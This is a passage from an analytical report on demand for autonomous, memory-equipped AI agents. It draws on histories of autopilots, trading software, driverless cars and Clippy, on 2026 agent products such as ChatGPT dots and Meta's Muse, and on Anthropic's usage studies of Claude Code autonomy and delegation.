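Factories still needed machinists after they adopted numerical control. Tools wore down, pieces of metal varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to be able to tell when a cut was going wrong. Later machines had their own computers, and many let the operator edit the program on the shop floor.

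The case fits Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's argument that owners may automate to reduce their dependence on well-paid workers. But a manager who wants control of the work has little reason to buy a machine that decides for itself what to produce.

### Aircraft

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an automatic pilot that kept an aeroplane level and on course. Airlines later bought systems that could follow a whole route, manage the engines and land in fog. The cockpit crew on long flights fell from as many as five people to two, as equipment took over the work of radio operators, navigators and flight engineers.

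Airliners still have two pilots, even though automatic systems now do most of the flying. Regulators require two, and pilots' unions have opposed any reduction. The cost of a crash also explains why airlines have been cautious. If removing one pilot saves $500 per flight and a crash costs $1 billion, the airline gains only if the change causes fewer than one extra crash in two million flights. That would be very hard to prove in advance, and the pilot's pay is a small part of the cost of a flight.

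Pilots are most useful when something unusual happens, but automation gives them less practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A person who takes over only in emergencies is therefore an imperfect safeguard, which supports part of Gwern's argument that people can lower quality. But the aircraft would not necessarily have been safer without pilots, since the autopilot had already disconnected.

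Boeing gave software too much authority in the 737 MAX. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a reading from one faulty sensor, and it contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing kept MCAS but changed it to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too high, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators had grounded the aircraft and would not have accepted the old design, so the redesign is weak evidence of what airlines themselves would have chosen.

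Owners of small aircraft do buy a system with more freedom than airline systems have. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, can choose an airport, notify air traffic control and land if the pilot is unable to fly. Airline systems leave the choice of airport to people. But Autoland makes that choice only when nobody would otherwise be flying the aircraft, and its goal of landing safely is fixed.

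### Algorithmic trading

Trading firms gave software more freedom because a good price can disappear before a person has time to read it. Their programs decide when to trade, how much and at what price, often in far less than a thousandth of a second. The firms keep the profits and bear most of the losses, and they can usually tell within a day how well a program has done, sooner than most other buyers of automation can.

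Those programs work within limits that people set, but a narrow goal does not make them safe. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report by American regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Fast traders began passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. The sale contributed to the Flash Crash, in which prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

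Gwern gives Knight Capital as an example of the dangers of speed. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it for inadequate controls. The commission's rules already required brokers to have automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market.

Trading did not return to people after either event. Exchanges and regulators added automatic pauses, and firms improved their limits and emergency switches. This is the clearest case of a market keeping highly autonomous software after costly failures. It also shows that firms can supervise a system without approving each action, if they can state in advance what it must not do. Traders can express many of their limits as amounts of money, but it is harder to set limits in advance for an agent that negotiates with a supplier or answers an employee's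 complaint.

### Driverless cars

Investors paid for driverless cars long before passengers did. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo. In February 2026, Waymo said it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Other companies spent heavily on self-driving cars and failed. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024.

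Taxi companies have an unusually strong reason to want full autonomy. A taxi with a safety driver costs at least as much to staff as an ordinary taxi, however rarely the driver touches the wheel, so the company saves on wages only when the driver leaves the car. A private car owner benefits even from software she has to supervise, because it makes driving less tiring. Carmakers therefore sell partial automation to drivers, while taxi companies pay for systems that need nobody at the wheel.

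A driverless taxi chooses its lane, speed and route, and the company's software may also decide where it waits for the next customer. The passenger chooses the destination. The company decides which streets the service covers, and its remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation. Most people would have no use for a taxi that chose their destination, so the absence of such taxis is not evidence of how much demand there is for open-ended agency in other work.

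### The Office Assistant

Microsoft added an animated helper to its Office software in 1997. The best-known version was a paperclip called Clippit, or Clippy, which offered to help when a user seemed to be writing a letter. Many users found it irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007.

The Office Assistant had a personality and took the initiative, but its help was poor, so its failure may not show that buyers dislike either trait. Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research had built a prototype, Lumière, that estimated from a user's actions whether she needed help and could keep a profile of what she already knew. The product used simpler rules for deciding when to appear and kept no such profile, so it could go on offering basic advice to someone who had written hundreds of letters.

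Whether an assistant should interrupt depends on how often its advice is useful. Suppose that good advice saves the user two minutes, and that each interruption takes 15 seconds whether or not the advice is good. Interrupting then saves time overall only if the advice is useful more than one time in eight. An assistant that is right one time in ten wastes three seconds per interruption on average, however friendly it looks. The same assistant might be worth having if it remembered which offers the user had refused.

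Office buyers also never paid for Clippy separately, so its failure is weak evidence of what people would spend on a better assistant. In 2025 Microsoft gave its AI assistant Copilot an animated character called Mico, which could turn into Clippy as a joke. It evidently thought a character could still attract users.

Some products have sold because of their personality and initiative. Sony's robot dog Aibo, launched in 1999, moved about and sought attention without instructions, and the first 3,000 offered in Japan sold out in about 20 minutes. Bandai sold tens of millions of Tamagotchis, electronic pets that demanded food and care at inconvenient times. Their owners enjoyed the kind of interruptions that Office users disliked. But Aibo and the Tamagotchi were toys, so they had no tasks to get wrong and could do almost no damage.

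### Did buyers want fixed goals?

In all four working technologies, buyers paid for systems that could act on their own, but chose the goals themselves. Manufacturers decided which parts a milling machine would make, and trading firms decided how much of their money a program could risk. This agrees with Drexler's view that people will hand over fast, tactical decisions and keep strategic ones.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in 1952 or even in 2010 could have built a useful machine that chose broad goals, so buyers had no chance to reject one. The examples are also all famous machines, few of which lack a clear purpose. Whether a goal counts as narrow also depends on how it is described. A trading program's goal could be described narrowly as selling 75,000 contracts or very broadly as making money.

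Open-ended agency is also in high demand when people supply it. Shareholders pay chief executives to choose a company's goals, and investors pay fund managers to find opportunities they had not thought of themselves. These jobs are among the best paid in the economy. A buyer who wants this work from a person could also want it from a machine that did it as well for less money. But employers can dismiss or sue a person, and they know from long experience how people tend to behave.

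These histories are most informative where technology could have gone further but buyers or regulators stopped it. Airliners could land themselves in the 1960s, yet airlines still employ pilots to monitor the landings. Trading firms keep their loss limits even though removing them would save a little time on every order. In both cases the limits protect against rare and very expensive failures. That reason would still apply to a machine capable of choosing its own goals, so it supports the pattern better than the past absence of such machines does.

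None of these technologies needed a persistent self-model. The law requires airlines to keep detailed records of each aircraft's faults and repairs. Mechanics and managers use these records, but the autopilot doesn't need them. Drexler expects AI agents to work the same way, with the developer keeping the record of their errors.

General-purpose AI changes the economics because one model can serve many goals. Engineers who have built an autopilot must start almost from the beginning to build a trading program, but a user can switch a language model from accounting to marketing by writing a new instruction. If a separate system for each task costs $1 million, and a general model costs $50 million to build plus $10,000 to adapt to each task, the general model is cheaper for a company with more than 50 tasks to automate. Once the general model exists, giving it a broader goal costs almost nothing.

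In the past, making a machine do more took more engineering, which a company would pay for only if it expected many customers. Developers can now give an AI more freedom across millions of users as an experiment, and withdraw it if they dislike the results. Companies will therefore probably try selling open-ended agency even if demand for it is uncertain.

Catalini and colleagues argue that, for automation in general, the cost of checking need not fall too. Engineers can test an autopilot against a long list of situations an aircraft may meet, and a driverless taxi company can begin with a few streets. Nobody can make a similar list for an agent that may do anything its user thinks of. Buyers who can't afford to check such an agent may keep its goals narrow for the same reason airlines kept their pilots.

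## What companies are selling and announcing

Memory was the first of the three properties to reach a mass market. OpenAI has added it to ChatGPT in stages since 2024, and at each stage users have had to decide less about what to store.

### Memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote short notes about the user, mostly when a message contained a strong cue such as "remember that". Fortune (2024) described an early demonstration in which an OpenAI employee asked only for a birthday card for her daughter, and ChatGPT produced a pink card with jellyfish and the girl's name and age. Users could delete the notes, but they did not update automatically, so in August a note about a July trip would still describe it as upcoming.

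In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads a user's past chats and writes memories from them without the user asking. At first it only supplemented the saved notes, because it wasn't good enough to work alone. OpenAI's June 2026 version replaced those notes. It combines information from many conversations, updates what is out of date and supplies the result as context for new chats.

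ChatGPT now writes a prose profile of the user, with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that they see only a summary of what the system has stored.

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests, success at recalling relevant facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Success at following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose answer depends on how much time has passed, it rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. These are large gains, but OpenAI designed the tests. If the later tests also used newer chat models, part of the improvement came from those models.

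The remaining errors matter more when software acts on what it remembers. A user can spot a mistake in a chatbot's draft itinerary before booking anything, but an agent may already have paid for the hotel. If a travel booking depends on three remembered facts, and each has an independent 82.8% chance of being right, all three will be right about 57% of the time.

None of the three tests measures whether ChatGPT knows what it is bad at. OpenAI has invested for two years in improving ChatGPT's model of the customer. The nearest thing to a self-model in OpenAI's account is a stored instruction about how ChatGPT should behave, such as "don't bring up Stan again", and even that records a user's wish.

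By the time OpenAI announced the rebuilt memory, it had cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold. It released the feature to paying subscribers first and planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks. In May it had followed a similar order with a more personal default model, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), could increase both people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives. Giving memory away makes more sense if it also keeps free users from leaving than if its only value to OpenAI is as a reason to subscribe.

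### Always-on agents

Stored context also lets software guess what a user wants before she asks. OpenAI tried this in September 2025 with Pulse, which researched topics overnight and presented a briefing in the morning. A year later, several companies were selling agents that could act on such guesses. SpaceX introduced Grok Bot in August 2026, Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. The start-up Instinct has a similar product.

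Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". At launch it was available to adults in the United States, through its own app or WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) lists jobs that range from sending an email to planning a year of exercise or setting up a business. The user supplies the goal, and Muse makes a plan and acts on it, which can include filling in forms and negotiating. It learns from conversations what matters to the user and keeps their data on an isolated virtual machine in Meta's data centres, not shared with other users. Meta says each person stays in control of their Muse.

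*Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse is free. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. That is roughly one adult in 30 in the two countries after six weeks. The figure shows wide curiosity, but setting up a free account takes little commitment, and Meta could advertise Muse to the billions of people who already use its apps. The number of people who still give Muse work after several months would be a better measure of demand.

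Dots learn about their users in much the same way. The Japanese version of OpenAI's launch text, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot learns from feedback and picks up how its user thinks and the quality of work she expects. It could therefore learn to avoid mistakes she has complained about. But OpenAI presents this as learning about the user, and the English version, *Introducing dots*, calls dots "an extension of you".

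OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of how much a dot does without being asked. A dot may notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and check the shop's price-match policy. It starts the refund request only after she approves. Another dot watches for flats within a budget. In the most open-ended example, a dot helps build a website for a side business, then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. Finding customers has no natural end, but the user still chose the business.

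OpenAI gives dots, its always-on AI agents, much more freedom to gather information than to act. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, explains that between conversations dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but only with tools that cannot change anything. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. In the United States, users approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

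This division makes commercial sense. Most of the value in the television example comes from noticing the lower price, because few people keep checking the price of something they already own. Skipping the approval would save her only seconds and expose OpenAI to complaints about refunds and unwanted purchases.

OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, which cut the lowest price for a personal user from $100 a month to $20. On the same day it announced that dots were on by default for large organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise. In September, Keverenge had reported that an administrator had to switch them on. Both changes show that OpenAI has become more confident in the product. They will also make demand harder to judge from user numbers, since many of the new users will have dots without having chosen to buy them.

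The best evidence that people will pay comes from Grok Bot. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November. This figure is more informative than Muse's larger one because it counts people who have a paid account and return each week. Yet Musk called the cost of running Grok Bot "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested that SpaceX was reducing the computing available to each user. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) describes a user who exhausted an allowance four days early. People clearly wanted more of the service at the price they were paying, but it is unknown whether enough of them would pay a price that covers its cost.

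### Agents for a single job

OpenAI makes a different offer to businesses. *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent for jobs such as resolving billing problems, supporting insurance claims or handling employees' IT requests. Each deployment starts with one specific job, and the agent receives only the information and system access that job requires. The customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. OpenAI's engineers and selected partners install it, so a company cannot simply sign up online.

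Presence answers OpenAI's own English-language support line. OpenAI reports that it resolves 75% of issues without human help, and that changes made over 10 days cut the share passed to people by 15 percentage points. Evidence from other companies is weaker than the description "battle-tested" suggests. Of the three companies OpenAI names, the bank BBVA was exploring voice support for everyday banking, IAG was exploring support during surges in demand, such as during severe weather, and the Japanese technology group SoftBank was testing conversations in Japanese.

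Such buyers care about escalation because an agent's mistakes can cost more than it saves. Suppose a company receives 1,000 calls, which would cost $6 each if people answered them all. If an agent answers them first for $1 each and passes 250 to people at the usual $6, the total cost falls from $6,000 to $2,500. But if each call the agent wrongly treats as resolved costs $50, 70 such mistakes cancel the saving. An agent that mishandles more than about 9% of the 750 calls it keeps therefore costs the company more than having no agent. The company would save money if the agent handed over more of the calls it would otherwise get wrong.

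Businesses are therefore paying for a form of self-monitoring, but the lasting record of mistakes is kept outside the agent. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, examines failed conversations and cases handed to a person. It proposes changes, and the customer's staff test them against the current version before approving any. This closely resembles Drexler's forecast that developers would collect errors centrally and correct the shared software. An agent that revised its understanding of itself might learn faster, but the customer would find it harder to know which version was answering calls.

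Dots differ from a bank's agent partly because less is at stake. A bank answers to regulators and thousands of callers, whereas a dot that suggests the wrong dinner annoys one person. Another reason is that a bank can write down its refund policy in advance. Few people have written down how they want their lives run, so a personal agent has to accept vaguer goals and learn the rest.

### Small models for routine work

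Much of the work inside these agents doesn't need the most capable model. Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents mostly repeat a few narrow operations. They estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three open-source agents made to large ones. By their figures, a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 billion to 175 billion. The research firm Gartner predicted in April 2025 that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general ones. Gartner was forecasting how much the models would be used, and a large model may still earn more revenue from fewer tasks.

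OpenAI has also turned to cheaper models, although they are still general ones. A large model, GPT-6 Astra, originally did all of a dot's work. In November OpenAI began to route some tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Later that month it released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). If tasks that made up 70% of an agent's cost moved to a model costing a seventh as much, the total bill would fall by 60%.

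Cheap models are therefore both an alternative to always-on agents and a component of them. A company with a single repetitive task can buy just a small model, and a company selling a personal agent can use the same kind of model to make constant background work affordable.

Routing also affects what persists. A dot keeps its name, permissions and knowledge of the user while one model reads her email and another compares prices. OpenAI therefore has to store whatever should persist in a place all of those models can use. Training a deep sense of identity into one model would help little if another did half the work, so it is cheaper to build the identity from notes and settings.

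### How sellers make money

Subscriptions are the most visible source of income. Dots now come with plans from $20 a month, and at their launch OpenAI also announced a $500 monthly plan, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. A flat fee gives the seller a reason to limit unprompted actions, because each one adds to its costs and brings in nothing extra. Charging for usage has the opposite effect.

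Suppose each background check costs the company two cents. The table shows its monthly profit from one user under a flat fee of $20 and under a charge of three cents a check:

| Checks per day | Monthly cost | Profit with flat fee | Profit with usage fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6 | $14 | $3 |
| 30 | $18 | $2 | $9 |
| 50 | $30 | −$10 | $15 |

Under a flat fee, a company earns most when its agent does just enough to keep the subscriber. If it charges by usage, it earns more when the agent finds more to do, whether or not the user needs the extra work. Real plans mix the two by including a usage allowance. OpenAI lowered the usage caps for new customers on its $200 plan the day it launched dots (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). An agent's initiative may therefore depend on how its seller charges as well as on what users want.

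*Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that dots are expensive to run partly because each has its own cloud computer. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. It may be selling dots below cost, in which case the $20 price is better evidence of its hopes for growth than of the profit in always-on agents.

Companies also gain from data. From the start, OpenAI could use saved memories to train its models unless a user opted out. Companies can also learn which product to build next from what people type. In 2025 OpenAI had one agent for browsing websites and another for writing long research reports. A team member found that people kept giving the browsing agent research tasks, such as investigating a trip and then booking it. OpenAI staff said this helped persuade the company to combine the two agents, in an interview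 published with Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. OpenAI can learn similar lessons from businesses through Presence, and it says that general insights from every deployment feed into its research.

Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse, its free agent, away from advertising, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Those conversations could show what people want to buy, which would be useful to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. If Meta keeps the promise, it will need another way to pay for Muse. By late September it was already connecting Muse to software that small businesses use.

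### The cost of leaving

An agent that has learned about its user is expensive to replace. Suppose a subscriber would need five hours to teach a new agent her preferences, accounts and current projects, and she values her time at $20 an hour. Switching then costs her $100. If she expects to keep the new agent for a year, an equally good rival has to be about $8 a month cheaper before she gains anything by switching. Her current supplier can therefore charge $20 a month when the rival charges $12.

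Economists who study switching costs expect companies to offer bargains to new customers and recover the money later. A free Muse and a $20 dot fit that pattern, but they also fit an ordinary price war. The theory also implies that companies gain most from memory that a rival can't copy.

Chatbot memories stored as plain-language notes are fairly easy to copy. A user can ask ChatGPT what it knows about her and paste the answer into another chatbot. In March 2026 Anthropic released a tool for importing memories from rivals in this way. Portable memory helps a newcomer attract users from the largest company, which benefits from making memory hard to move.

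An agent's connections to apps, websites and people may do more than its notes to keep customers from leaving, and they don't require the agent to have a model of itself. A dot can link to more than 4,000 apps, with rules about what it may do in them. Ortiz reports that it can now sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address. Customers who leave OpenAI would then have to give a new address to every colleague and shop that used the old one.

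### Plans for permanent AI workers

In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told Axios that he expected AI employees with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords to appear on company networks within about a year. Products have moved in that direction. OpenAI's launch page for dots advertises specialist dots for organisations, and Fried reports that the company eventually envisages teams of dots working together. Zuckerberg has broader plans for consumers. In an essay published a month before Muse, he promised everyone an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf" on their relationships, health and career.

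An AI worker of this kind has an identity much like an employee number. An employer needs it to see which agent changed a record, limit what each agent can open, and shut off access when something goes wrong. The employer's own software can hold this information, so a role called "accounts assistant" can last for years while the company replaces the model that fills it every few months.

Investor filings deserve more weight than speeches because misleading investors in a filing is punishable by law. Anthropic's filing before its stock-market listing disclosed purchase agreements totalling $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and listed failure to secure more computing as a major risk. These commitments show that Anthropic expects enormous demand for AI. They are much weaker evidence of demand for persistent AI workers, since the same data centre can train a model,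 run a coding agent for an hour or answer a student's question. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft of its own filing in June 2026.

The cluster of launches between August and September is stronger evidence of demand if the companies reached their decisions independently than if some followed others. Suppose each company's private research is right 70% of the time, and an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the demand exists. Three launches, each based on independent and favourable research, should raise her estimate to about 93%. If two of the companies merely followed the first, her estimate should rise only to 70%.

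Rivalry probably influenced when OpenAI released dots more than whether it built them. Forlini writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that agents that act unprompted were the next step, and Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*, describes dots as a bet that OpenAI can extend its lead with consumers to agents. But SpaceX introduced Grok Bot before Meta launched Muse, and Isa Fulford, who worked on OpenAI's agent in 2025, said in the Sequoia interview that later versions should do things "without you having to even ask". Three weeks is also too short a time to build something like dots from scratch.

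### Suleyman's objection and Microsoft's products

*We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, an August 2025 essay by Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, warns companies against building "seemingly conscious AI". He uses the term for a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness convincingly enough for people to believe it is conscious, whether or not it feels anything.

Suleyman lists the ingredients as fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, intrinsic motivation, planning and autonomy. He thinks developers could combine them within two or three years, using existing models and ordinary software. He worries that users would become attached to such systems and campaign for their rights, which would distract from the interests of people and animals. He wants companies to stop encouraging the idea that their AI is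 conscious, and to design products that remind users of what they are dealing with.

Suleyman's argument is strong in that it does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. A company can stop its AI from claiming to suffer without settling what suffering is. The argument is a weaker guide to which features to avoid, because memory and planning are useful on their own and customers already pay for products that have both. Suleyman accepts this, but he objects to combining such features, and above all to presenting the result as a person.

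Microsoft has since shipped several of the ingredients. In October 2025 it gave Copilot long-term memory and Mico, an animated character that changes colour and expression during a conversation. In February 2026 it previewed Copilot Tasks, which does jobs in the background, can repeat them on a schedule, and asks for consent before spending money or sending messages. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which companies use to register AI agents and control their access. OpenAI is bringing its specialist dots to Agent 365.

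These products are mostly consistent with what Suleyman wrote. Microsoft sells memory, limited initiative and a friendly face, and presents Copilot as an assistant that serves its user. Mico comes closest to breaking his rule, because an expressive face invites the feelings he warned about. So far Microsoft has given up little by following the rule, since an accounts department gains nothing from software that says it is afraid of being switched off. Following the rule would mean giving up more in companionship products, where much of what the customer buys is the impression of a person.

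## What usage records show

Companies that run AI agents can measure how much freedom users give the agents, because their servers log when users switch off approvals, hand over longer jobs or stop interrupting. Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies of such logs.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Part of its data comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The rest comes from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Anthropic could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message. For privacy reasons, Claude rather than a person read and classified the records.

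A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the median turn barely changed, lasting about 45 seconds. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Long turns are rare, but they account for a larger share of Claude's working time than of its turns. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long one takes up about 6% of the working time.

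The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users used it differently and that people returning from the holidays switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. If a change in users can lower the figure, it could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

### Are users holding agents back?

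Anthropic concludes from three pieces of evidence that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. First, the longest turns lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so something besides the models' ability was probably changing. Second, among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Third, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

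The comparison with METR is the weakest of these because, as Anthropic points out, time horizons don't measure how long an agent runs. An agent that took 40 minutes to do a job that takes a person five hours would be working at the limit of its measured ability without producing a long turn. And at a 50% success rate, a user who stops the agent early to check its progress may already be giving it as much autonomy as is useful to her.

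The smooth rise has other explanations. People switch to a new model at different times and need time to learn what it can do, so a sudden gain in ability could produce a gradual change in use. In the figures for Anthropic's staff, people intervened less as Claude succeeded more, which is what would happen if they were matching their supervision to its ability, with no overhang.

Most short turns are probably short because the task is small. A user who asks Claude to rename a variable gets a short turn however much she trusts the agent.

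Anthropic could test its claim directly by letting Claude run longer by default for a random group of users, then comparing the value of the finished work with the harm from its mistakes. If the overhang is real, a developer could increase demand for long jobs by making it easier for users to see what the agent is doing, even without a better model.

### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Because users have to change a setting to do this, their choice is better evidence of what they want than a default would be.

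Some of the increase may arise because people who use auto-approval are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always use auto-approval and the other 800 never do. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second are still using the product after 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 43% (120 of 280 users), although nobody has changed their habits.

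Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. If interruptions were independent, a four-turn session would contain at least one about 31% of the time for experienced users and 19% of the time for those with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to people no longer checking every step in advance and instead watching for trouble. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Either way, many experienced users want an agent that acts without asking but that they can still stop.

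Similarly, in the API data, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, which fits Gwern's argument about the cost of keeping a person in the loop.

Overall, 73% of API tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. Eighty per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But an API customer's staff may also review the work later, and Anthropic can't see that review.

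Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the company is already investing in a form of self-monitoring. The logs don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, and unnecessary questions waste the user's attention.

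Software engineering made up nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Coding's share of jobs could be much smaller. If a coding job needs ten times as many tool calls as other jobs, one coding job in every 11 is enough to produce half the calls. Most of the detailed evidence about supervision comes from Claude Code, and programmers can test an agent's work by running it. A lawyer who has to read every clause of a contract may be slower to let an agent act without approval.

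### Who plans and who executes

The length of a turn is weak evidence of who chose the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

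On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. This resembles the split that Drexler predicted between strategic and tactical decisions. The 70% figure probably understates users' control over goals, because choosing what to build counts the same as choosing between two ways to build it. A user who set the goal but left the other nine of ten planning decisions to Claude would score only 10%.

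Some users handed much of the planning to Claude. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept more than 80% of the execution decisions.

People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. An instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice's session, and about 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert's. Much of this gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After allowing for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up a five-point scale of expertise. That is about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

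Expertise also affected results. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as a passed test, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users at intermediate level or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. Yet in sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs succeeded 29% of the time, close to the 34% for people in them. Claude Code therefore seems to replace some coding skill while making knowledge of the subject more useful. In terms of the economic theory, the elasticity of substitution between computing and human attention may be high for writing code and low for deciding what the code should do.

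The study leaves out sessions that run without a person typing instructions, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. So users probably make a smaller share of decisions across Claude Code as a whole than in the interactive sessions.

### Delegation in the Economic Index

Anthropic has also tracked ordinary conversations since early 2025, in a series of reports called the Economic Index. It calls a conversation automated if the user hands over the task, and augmented if the two work on it together or the user is learning. The automated group includes "directive" conversations, where the user gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with little discussion. Anthropic (2026), in the January edition, *Economic primitives*, compares three samples from Claude.ai, its chatbot site:

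| Sample | Collaborative | Delegated | Directive (part of delegated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive use, in which users delegate tasks fully, rose sharply by August, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by November. Anthropic still sees a long-term trend towards automation because the November share was higher than January's, but three samples are too few to establish a trend.

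The share of tasks people delegate on Claude.ai can fall even when they delegate more overall, because coding has been moving to other products. Suppose people bring 100 tasks to the chatbot. They delegate 28 of the 40 coding tasks and 21 of the other 60, so the delegated share is 49%. Half of the coding tasks then move to Claude Code, where people delegate 18 of the 20. The chatbot's delegated share falls to 44%, while the total delegated across both products rises from 49 tasks to 53.

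This effect can't account for the whole change in November, because collaborative use rose across many kinds of work. Anthropic suggests that new features, including persistent memory, may also have encouraged people to collaborate with Claude. If so, memory and autonomy would be partly separate products, and better memory could increase demand for collaboration. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and it introduced file creation and reusable instructions in the same months.

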